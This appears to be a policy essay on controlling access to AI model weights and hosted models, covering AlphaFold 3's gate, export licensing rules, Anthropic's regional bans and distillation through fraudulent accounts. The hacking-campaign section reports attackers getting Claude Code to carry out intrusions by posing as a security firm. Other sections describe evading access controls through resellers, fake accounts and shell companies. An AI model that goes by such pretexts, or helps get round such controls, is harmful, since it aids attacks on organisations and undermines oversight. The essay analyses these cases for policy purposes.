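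Many users also get a gated model from someone other than its developer. Volunteer groups and small companies convert popular models into formats that run faster or on cheaper machines. Three of these groups accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. One of the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025 was a converted copy of a small Llama model. Meta gates its Llama models on Hugging Face, but its licence lets others redistribute them, and a group that posts a converted copy doesn't have to make users fill in a form. For such models, Meta mainly learns through the gate about users who come to its own page.

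### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules and how they fit together. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses it to look for new drugs. The two companies described the model in the journal *Nature* in May 2024 but at first offered it only through a website, where scientists could not test how proteins would behave with potential drugs.

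Google DeepMind said that the website balanced access for research against the company's commercial interests, according to *Nature*'s news report, part of which appears in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the results without the code or the weights. The company quickly promised to release the tool within half a year, and did so on 11 November 2024, according to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024). Anyone can download the code, but scientists have to apply for the weights.

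Applicants who fill in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form give:

- their name, country of residence and work email address;
- a Google account, which they use to download the file;
- the name and country of their organisation, with a web page confirming that it exists.

The company aims to reply within two or three working days and can refuse anyone at its sole discretion. It accepts only people at non-commercial organisations, such as universities, research institutes, news organisations and government bodies. They may share the weights only within their own organisation. They may publish the model's predictions but may not use them to train a similar model, which would be a form of distillation. Google's terms for another biology model, AlphaGenome, also ban commercial use (Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*).

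This is more thorough than most gates on Hugging Face, and Google DeepMind could trace a leak more easily than Meta could in 2023. Each file contains an identifier tied to one application, and the company may keep the applicant's records for a long time, even if the applicant deletes their Google account. If a copy appeared online with the identifier intact, Google could find out whose it was, which gives a careful recipient a strong reason not to share the file.

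Google's terms also make a leaked copy less valuable to law-abiding users, because scientists may use the weights only if they received them directly from Google. Boston University's computing service installs the software for everyone but tells users to request their own copy of the weights.

The form is a poor test of whether someone is dangerous. It mainly establishes that the applicant works for a real organisation that isn't a business. A small company working on a neglected disease does not qualify, nor does an independent scientist, but a malicious university employee probably would. These criteria make much more sense for protecting Isomorphic Labs from competitors than for preventing misuse.

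### Leakage and replication

Competitors built similar models without needing a leaked copy of AlphaFold 3. In September 2024, four months after the *Nature* paper and two months before Google DeepMind released its weights, the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November, under a licence that allows commercial use. The Chinese company ByteDance released a reproduction of AlphaFold 3 called Protenix. In their developers' tests, these models were roughly as accurate as AlphaFold 3. A drug company that Google would have refused could therefore lawfully get a good substitute within days of the AlphaFold 3 weights' release.

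Gated access can thus fail because someone passes on the weights or because someone else builds an equivalent model. A developer's response to one of these failures may not address the other.

| Measure | Effect on leaks | Effect on replication |
|---|---|---|
| Approving fewer recipients | Fewer people who could leak the file | None, though refused applicants have more reason to build a substitute |
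| Putting an identifier in each copy | Deters recipients and may reveal the source | None |
| Offering hosted access only | Users have no file to leak, but thieves may still steal it | Little: Chai-1 appeared while AlphaFold 3 was available only through a website |
| Publishing less about the method | None | Slows other developers, but also makes the science harder to check |
| Forbidding users to train rivals on the outputs | None | Closes one route, if the developer can detect violations |

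Leaks are usually faster than replication. LLaMA leaked in seven days, whereas the first substitute for AlphaFold 3 took about four months. A leak also provides the exact model for free, while replication requires money, data and people who know the field.

But replication can do more than a leak to make a gate pointless. Law-abiding organisations tend to avoid leaked files, as European banks in the 1990s avoided smuggled browsers and bought lawful encryption products, but they have no reason to avoid Boltz-1. Replication also depends much less on how well the developer runs the gate. MIT's researchers would still have released their model even if Google DeepMind had interviewed every applicant in person.

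AlphaFold 3 may have been unusually easy to replace, because its developers had published the method and it cost far less to train than a leading language model. A small team with a modest budget could not reproduce the most capable general-purpose models. AlphaFold 3 is more comparable to other specialised scientific models, whose methods universities routinely publish.

### Vouching, screening and watching

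*Know Your Scientist*, by Jonathan Feldman, Tal Feldman and Annie Antón, is the most detailed proposal for checking users of biological AI. It adapts banks' customer checks into three tiers. They argue that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a biological design is dangerous, so providers should also consider whether they trust the person making the design.

In the first tier, scientists apply through their own institution, which confirms their identity, reviews the project and vouches for them. The provider keeps a list of trusted institutions and requires more of those institutions for riskier models. It also refuses anyone on the US government's lists of sanctioned people, terrorist organisations and restricted foreign entities. Independent scientists and small companies can ask an institution to sponsor them. Small companies can also pay an outside firm to vet them, if such firms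 emerge.

The second tier screens the model's outputs. If a result looks dangerous, the provider can hold it back while a person compares it with the scientist's declared project. A vaccine researcher may have a good explanation for a result that would be alarming from someone working on an unrelated subject. The third tier monitors for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated warnings or work that drifts from the stated purpose. A person has to review the case before the provider suspends anyone.

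Downloaded weights can support only the first tier, because the other two depend on monitoring. The institution could do some of the monitoring itself, but the developer would have to trust it to do so. Feldman, Feldman and Antón acknowledge that their scheme works only if developers do not release the weights. They suggest that the US government could use research funding or export controls to keep the riskiest models on hosted services.

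Google DeepMind's form for AlphaFold 3 does not quite meet the first tier, because applicants name an institution but the institution does not have to vouch for them. The AlphaFold website could support all three tiers, but it would be a strange place to start while anyone can download Boltz-1 and run it unmonitored. The scheme makes most sense for a future model that has no open equivalent.

The paper acknowledges that a hostile state could set up a front institution and that no access system fully stops a trusted insider. It predicts that the system would work best against people acting alone, who would find it hard to get an institution's backing. It also argues that the burden on legitimate scientists would be small, since they already need approval for laboratory work and grants.

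The experience of banks suggests that this is too optimistic. A university that vouches for someone takes on a risk and gets little in return, especially if the person is a visiting scholar or an outsider, so the easiest course is to say no. *Know Your Scientist* treats a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign that the person may be a risk, but the university may just not want the paperwork. The proposal would also let providers share lists of people and institutions they have cut off. That would stop a dangerous user from moving to another provider, but a mistaken entry would shut an innocent scientist out of other providers too. *Know Your Scientist* leaves appeals to each provider, which seems a serious gap given these consequences.

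*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a working program that screens designs, signs a record of each decision and varies access according to the risk and the user's verified status. The program can connect to an outside service for identity checks, but somebody still has to run that service and decide which institutions to trust.

### The case for a leaky gate

Defenders of gated downloads can reply that even an imperfect gate may set norms for responsible conduct, give the developer legal grounds to act, and deter casual misusers.

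Some evidence supports the effect on norms. After the LLaMA leak, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights, although his company exists to share models. Stella Biderman, who runs the open research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that ignoring developers' good-faith attempts to share technology would make it harder for people to release things. But the norm did not stop other researchers from openly helping to distribute the files, and Meta itself soon moved to wider release.

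A developer has a stronger legal case against recipients than against anyone else. A recipient who accepts a licence and then leaks the file has broken an agreement, and an identifier like the one in AlphaFold 3 could help to prove it. Someone who downloads the weights from a torrent has made no such agreement, so the developer has to rely on a copyright that may not exist. Legal risk also deters a drug company more than a fraudster or a foreign army, because the company has more to lose. It would be foolish to build a product on weights it had no right to use, so Google's terms probably did keep companies away from AlphaFold 3 itself.

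For about a week, Meta's application form kept LLaMA from people who might have misused it casually. After that, the main obstacle was that the model was hard to run, and running it has since become much easier. Gated access might delay misuse longer if the developer approved dozens of recipients instead of thousands and could trace each copy.

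## Licensing the export of weights: the US rule of 2025 and the Chinese draft of 2026

Meta and Google DeepMind decided for themselves who could have their weights. In January 2025 the US government tried to take over part of that decision for the most powerful models by requiring a licence to send their weights abroad. It never enforced the requirement and formally withdrew it in November 2026, a month after China proposed its own licensing system. Both governments treated openly released weights more leniently, so a developer could face more legal restrictions for giving a model to a few vetted recipients than for giving it to everyone.

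### The American rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It mostly covered chips, but it also added the weights of some models to the list of controlled items, under classification number 4E091.

The number covered the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for what a model can do. It did not control smaller models because companies around the world already stored their weights and foreign developers offered similar models, so a control would have achieved nothing.

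BIS classed the weights as technology, which brought them under the deemed-export rule. But it exempted people who worked for companies based in the United States or in 18 favoured countries, so most laboratories did not have to check their staff's nationality.

The check applied to companies instead, and depended on where the recipient was located and where it, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered. The favoured countries included Germany but not India.

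| Recipient of the weights | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|
| German company, at its office in Germany | No licence, if the recipient met security conditions |
| German company, at its office in India | The same |
| Indian company, at its office in Germany | A licence, which BIS would normally grant |
| Indian company, at its office in India | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| Any company, at an office in China | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |

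The other favoured countries included Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Spain and Ireland were on the list, but other European Union members, including Poland and Austria, were not.

An exporter who wanted to send weights for storage abroad without a licence had to make sure that the recipient had taken specified security measures against theft and diversion. BIS was worried that a single diversion could be permanent, but it gave companies until January 2026 to comply.

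The rule would probably have stopped very few transfers, and for American developers it was closer to a security standard than to a ban. BIS observed that developers kept their best closed weights to themselves, so the main foreign destination was a data centre serving the developer's own customers. An American developer that met the security conditions could have put its weights in such a data centre without a licence, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. People in India or Poland could still have used the model through an API, since BIS placed no new restrictions on hosted access.

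The US rule could have been more of a burden for foreign developers. BIS claimed authority over closed weights trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology, as nearly all did. A French company sending its own model to a customer in Brazil might have needed permission from BIS.

### A threshold that open models could raise

BIS excluded published weights of any size, as well as versions made by training a published model further, up to a limit of at least 2 × 10²⁵ extra operations.

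Another exclusion covered closed models that were weaker than the best open model. Suppose the best open model was about as capable as one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would not have needed a licence, but one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would. If a developer anywhere in the world then published an open model as capable as one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, neither closed model would have needed a licence.

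This turned the idea of marginal risk into a formula, but it also meant that a Chinese company could loosen an American export control by publishing a model's weights. If the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the open ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, the control on any one model would have lapsed within about a year.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were unsure which parts still applied. The government removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026. This episode does not show whether licensing weights would have reduced misuse,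 because no exporter ever had to apply for a license.

### The trouble with checking applicants

If the rule had taken effect, a non-profit laboratory that had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, better than any open model, could have posted the weights for anyone to download, including people in China. It would not have needed a licence, because the rule excluded published weights.

The control would have applied if the laboratory, worried about misuse, had offered the weights only to universities it had checked, on condition that they did not share them. A German university could have received the weights if it met the security conditions. To send them to an Indian university, the laboratory would have had to apply for a licence that BIS expected to refuse.

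BIS sensibly exempted weights that were already public, since requiring a licence for something anyone can download is pointless. It also chose not to control the initial publication of weights, for a separate reason: it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. For instance, small companies had built good translation software on open models, and independent researchers used them to study safety. BIS also knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so in January 2025 this gap in the controls was still theoretical.

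Few companies would probably have given away a valuable model to avoid applying for a licence. A company put off by the application would more likely have kept the model on its own servers, which the rule did not control either. The rule would mainly have discouraged gated downloads, since open publication and hosting were both easier. A university or charity with nothing to sell might have been more tempted to publish.

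The end of 4E091 removed most of this problem. Technology that BIS has not listed generally needs a licence only for embargoed countries or for certain recipients and uses, so a laboratory can now share unpublished weights with most foreign universities. The problem would return if BIS listed weights again. The government can also restrict a single company's models, as it did with its letters to Anthropic in June 2026.

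### How much of a gate is too much?

Whether a developer loses the published exclusion by gating access to its weights depends on two conditions in section 734.7, which eCFR reproduces: the item must be publicly available, and recipients must be free to pass it on. The answer is clear for some gates and doubtful for others.

| How the developer releases the weights | Available to the public? | Free to pass on? | Published? |
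|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Download for anyone who gives an email address | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Download for anyone who proves their identity | Arguable | Yes | Unsettled |
| Download for academics only | No, until one of them reposts it | Yes | Probably not at first |
| Transfer to approved laboratories that must not share it | No | No | No |

It is hard to say whether weights released behind an identity check count as published. One of the regulation's examples of publication is a subscription open "without restriction to any individual who desires to obtain or purchase" the information. A developer could argue that a passport check is a formality if everyone who completes it gets the file. An official could answer that the check is a restriction, particularly on people without passports. The argument would be much weaker if the developer also turned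 away people of certain nationalities.

Under an older version of the section, gated releases could more easily count as published. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software* then treated information as published once it became "generally accessible to the interested public", which could mean a community such as the scientists in one discipline. A free download for all biologists might have qualified. BIS replaced that wording in 2016, but some guidance still uses it. *publicy available*, a page from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, combines the old and new tests in one sentence, and a scientist who relied on the first half could easily misjudge a release.

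It is also unclear whether weights count as published if their licence restricts use. Meta lets people redistribute its Llama models but forbids some uses. Read literally, a ban on military use restricts how people use the weights, not who can receive them, so the weights could still count as published. A clause requiring every recipient to impose the same terms on the next would be closer to a restriction on redistribution.

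It is also unclear whether leaked weights count as published, because the section does not specify who has to make the item public. If the LLaMA torrent counted as publication, a thief could end an export control by posting the file. If it did not, thousands of people would hold a controlled item, many unknowingly.

The section also counts material as published when its author submits it to researchers doing fundamental research, intending to make it public if it is accepted for publication or presentation. The examples include datasets, algorithms and "some other representation of knowledge", which could perhaps cover weights. This provision might help a developer who wants to check recipients first and publish later, but it would not help one who means to keep access gated.

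### Licensing publication itself

The government could treat both kinds of release alike by requiring a licence for open ones too. In the United States, that would raise First Amendment problems. Requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, meaning a speaker needs official permission first, and American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterwards. Appeals courts in the encryption cases brought by Bernstein and Junger agreed that source code is protected speech, but neither case settled whether the government could require a licence to publish it.

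Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. The judges in Junger's case compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. No expert can read a file of 405 billion weights in that way, and nobody wrote the individual numbers. But researchers publish weights to share what they have found, and other researchers who study them learn things that no written description would convey.

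In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in October, Ben Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections anyway. The advantage is that the system could then survive whichever way the courts decide. Based on the Ninth Circuit's complaints about encryption licensing, these protections might be narrow criteria, a firm deadline for decisions and prompt review by a court.

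Those protections create problems when a release cannot be undone. If the developer may publish once officials miss the deadline, a dangerous model could be released because a test took too long. A judge might also need to see classified evidence about what the model can do. A government lawyer who thinks weights are merely functional would see no reason to accept either problem. But without a deadline, officials can refuse by doing nothing, and a model that waits a year for an answer may be obsolete. A defender of free speech could object that licensing publication is unacceptable even with a fair procedure.

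Vagle's approach looks right for a rule that covers open releases. The Diffusion Rule needed it much less, because it covered only weights that their owners had chosen not to publish. Exempting open models kept BIS out of the most difficult lawsuit, although BIS did not give the First Amendment as its reason for the exemption.

### China's draft

China has proposed to license publishing, though very lightly. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, a draft addition to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

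The journalist Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes the technical limits in the annex. The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

China's first test is the American threshold. Its second test covers models that fall below that threshold because they use only a fraction of their weights at a time, as many large models do. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training it would take 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations. That is less than a tenth of the American threshold,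 but China's second test would still cover the model.

The threshold in the ranking test shifts over time, as it did in the American exemption for weaker models. A company could lose or gain a licensing duty because a competitor released a better model, even if its own model hadn't changed. That makes the test a poor rule for a company planning a sale six months ahead, although it tracks officials' concerns more closely than a count of weights does.

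According to Rong, three Chinese models have more than 2 trillion weights: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Only ERNIE 5.0 would be much affected, because it is closed. The ministry's announcement excludes technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so the open versions of the other models would be exempt.

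The Chinese draft would also ban some technology exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the ban would cover models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work. It would also cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need only a licence, presumably because defenders also use it.

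### Where the file goes

In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson explains that the draft's licence requirement depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a model through an API, a website or an app receives no such technology, so the company would need no licence. Small versions that run on a user's own device would also be exempt. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would require a licence, but a developer that owns the cloud service there could get one automatically.

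The spokesperson promised the same automatic licence to companies that release AI technology as open source, and said they could export it almost the same day they report it. Under the draft, a developer therefore reports the release and gets a licence, and the control ends once the weights are public. American law required neither step for an open release, so BIS would have learned of one at the same time as the public.

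An automatic licence will not stop a dangerous release if officials grant it as promised, but it gives them notice and a procedure they could tighten later. An applicant who wants to send closed weights to a single foreign customer still faces a fuller review than one who publishes weights to the world, so China would keep a milder version of the paradox in the US rule.

| | US rule of 2025 | Chinese draft of 2026 |
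|---|---|---|
| Foreigners use a hosted model | No licence | No licence |
| Developer posts weights openly | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Developer stores closed weights on its own servers abroad | No licence in most countries, if secure | Automatic licence possible |
| Developer sends closed weights to a foreign company | Depends on the location of the company and its parent | Licence |
| Status | Never enforced, now rescinded | Draft, with registration already required |

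One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately and applies until the final catalogue comes into force. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. The requirement also covers deals that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, then report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

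The registration has some features of a bank's customer check, but it only creates a record and does not lead to refusals. It also suits open releases poorly, because a developer who posts a file cannot name the recipients. Even so, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster and cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

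The rule on foreign owners seems to be a response to the case of Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents. In 2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and that December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began to investigate within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus gave up the sale in August. Rong sees the case as an important reason for the new controls. A company can transfer its technology abroad by moving its staff or selling its shares, and checking who downloads a file would not reveal either.

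The draft is narrower than some developers had feared. In July, Reuters had reported that officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limits on foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (recalled in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The companies would have lost their foreign customers under such limits. Under the draft, a company can keep selling hosted access to anyone and has to apply for a license only when it hands over the technology.

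### From weights to computing power

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) abolished 4E091 and replaced it with checks on who uses advanced chips. Chinese companies could not import the best chips freely, but they had been able to rent time on them in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company based in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of these places.

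According to Morrison Foerster, the rule becomes relevant above a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip at the main US cutoff for advanced chips scores 4,800, so it takes 2,500 of them to reach the limit, or fewer if the chips are faster. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A small company renting a few dozen chips is therefore well below the limit, and the checks fall mainly on customers large enough to train or run an advanced model.

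Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This investigation covers more than the licence requirement does. If a shareholder in Shanghai owns 20% of a Singaporean company, the data centre should find that shareholder, but the company needs no special treatment if its headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore. Nor does a company need special treatment just because a Chinese citizen runs it from Singapore. Because the rule depends on where companies and owners are, it avoids some of the unfairness of a passport test, but it leaves owners many ways to hide behind other companies.

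BIS had asked for something similar in 2025. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies to be suspicious if they were helping to train a controlled model for a customer based outside the favoured countries, and to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. In the new rule, the computing service matters even if no weights cross a border.

Computing power is easier to control than weights in one respect, because a data centre can cut off a company that rents its chips, whereas a stolen file of weights keeps working. The data centre can also watch for changes in its customers, as a bank does. If an existing customer comes under Chinese ownership and uses more than the limit, the data centre may need a new licence to keep serving it. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get one.

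The new checks can slow a Chinese company that wants to build or run its own leading model on rented American technology. They will not replace a gate on weights, because they do nothing to stop a criminal who has already downloaded a model and needs only a few processors to run it.

The licence requirements will also stop some harmless work. A Chinese-owned medical company in Malaysia may need the same licence as a military contractor if it uses enough computing power, although BIS will consider each application on its merits. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it does not consider them a comparable threat. But the same chips can also train a language model, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know both who owns its customer and what the customer is using the chips for.

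The shell-company experiments suggest that much will depend on enforcement. A data centre earns money from a large customer and has little reason to search for a hidden parent company unless it expects to be caught. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. It now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. Even chips for a Malaysian university with no Chinese connection will need a licence, because BIS considers Malaysia a likely route for diversion.

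## Regional bans on Claude and the accounts that got around them

Anthropic stopped serving companies with Chinese majority owners in September 2025, more than a year before the US government told data centres to look for Chinese parent companies. Anthropic hosts Claude, so it can close accounts, but excluded people and companies have opened thousands of them. In the largest cases Anthropic has described, it found these users through their behaviour after they had gained access.

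### Who may not use Claude

Anthropic publishes a list of countries where it offers Claude, which leaves out China and Russia. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) sets out whom the rules exclude:

- people who are physically in an unlisted country;
- companies registered in an unlisted country, and their employees wherever they work;
- companies anywhere that people or organisations from an unlisted country control.

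The ownership rule dates from 4 September 2025 and covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unlisted countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that Chinese firms had kept using Claude through subsidiaries abroad. It argued that China can compel such firms to help its intelligence services, and that they might also distil Claude to build competing models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the rule the first public move of its kind by a major US AI company and reported that it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

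The 50% threshold is more lenient than the 25% that many banks use, but applying it still requires tracing ownership through intermediate companies. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Indonesia. Multiplying the stakes, as a bank would, gives the Beijing company 36% of the software firm. But Anthropic's wording also covers ownership structures that give control, and the Beijing company controls the software firm through the holding company. A start-up with two Chinese investors holding 20% each would be allowed.

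As written, the rules depend on location, employer and ownership, not citizenship. A Russian who lives in New Zealand and works for a local firm may use Claude, but a New Zealander who works for a Russian company may not. In November 2026, Russian media reported the employee rule as a new ban, but Meduza found that Anthropic's page was identical to its May version.

### Sixteen million exchanges

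In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they wanted the answers for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these details:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities it was after | Evidence linking the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
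| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools, interpreting images | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

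MiniMax was responsible for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Metadata that leads to particular employees would be strong evidence, if Anthropic read it correctly. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their services. It expressed high confidence in its conclusions but published only a description of the evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories and campaigns for strong export controls, so it has an interest in people believing its account.

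Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from resellers. The resellers spread their traffic over many accounts, and when Anthropic closed one, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The accounts were also hard to spot individually. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could reach alone. The prompts looked innocent too. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned conclusions. Hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the operation by sending tens of thousands of variations on such prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Someone reviewing applications one at a time would have had little chance of noticing this pattern.

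Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The company responded by improving its detection and sharing information with other laboratories and cloud providers. It also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. These routes usually exist to widen access, so stricter checks will also burden students and small companies.

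In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). That is more than it had attributed to the other three combined, although better detection may explain part of the difference. In September, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had passed their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented its answers as their own (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, 2026). This exposed sensitive military and government data, so it may have harmed the customers more than Anthropic.

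### A hacking campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a spy group it linked to the Chinese state had also gained access to Claude. The group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations around the world, and broke into a small number of them. Its members told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

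The regional rules already excluded such a group, but they did not stop people willing to lie. Anthropic's monitoring detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, closed the accounts it found, and told the victims and the authorities. Some of the break-ins had succeeded before monitoring cut the campaign short.

A passport check at the start might have done no better, since an intelligence service can supply real documents and a real company. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models while people are using them. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari finds them ready only against users of low to medium capability, and only if whoever runs the model cooperates. Ansari also notes that nobody has worked out how to apply customer checks to API requests,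 which arrive in huge numbers and often come from other programs.

Monitoring also turns up less dramatic abuse. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

### What the resellers sell

A reseller can send requests for Claude to a cheaper model and keep the difference, and the customer cannot easily tell. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. It uses obscure questions with numerical answers, chosen because the official model consistently gives the same answer, even if it is wrong. Other models give that answer much less often. If a reseller's "Claude" departs from those answers far more than Claude itself does, the customer is probably not getting the official service.

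In trials with 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions that might have made a reseller money and raised no false alarms. Fang and colleagues then examined 28 models offered on six reseller platforms. Seven gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model, and six of those were sold as Claude.

| Advertised model | Offers tested | Offers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 4 |
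| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 0 |

On the worst platform, the supposed Opus 4.6 gave a different answer 48% of the time, compared with 4% for the real one. Two of the other Opus results were close to the cutoff. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate, because the test cannot show why the answers differ. The test may also miss a reseller who replaces only a small share of requests.

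Sellers may cheat on Claude because it is expensive, and perhaps also because many of their buyers cannot complain to Anthropic. The regional ban therefore still affects some people who get around it, because they pay for Claude and receive something worse. But five of the eleven Claude offers passed the test. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on only one. An audit of Opus 4.6 costs $0.24, so a laboratory planning to collect millions of answers could easily check what it was buying.

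From 20 November 2026, OpenAI screens resellers, the outside services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). This seems sensible because there are far fewer resellers than customers, but it will work only on resellers that want to stay legitimate.

### The price of a fake account

Many online services verify new users by sending a code to their phone number. Vendors with racks of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index, launched in December 2025, of what these codes cost for more than 500 platforms. The study behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries.

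Over the year to July 2025, a phone verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. These averages cover many platforms and are not the price of a Claude account, which may also need a working payment method, but they suggest that a phone check adds little to the expense. At the average American price, codes for 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked only 21% of the time. At that rate, a buyer who paid for every attempt would spend about $30,000, a trivial sum for a company training a large AI model.

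The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Such rules help most where a fake account has to look local. Before national elections, prices rose by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, which show users each other's numbers, presumably because people running influence campaigns needed local numbers. Prices for Facebook did not rise. If a provider accepts numbers from dozens of countries, people creating fake accounts can avoid the high prices by buying numbers from the cheapest country. When Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors withdrew Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

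### Is distillation an abuse?

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November.

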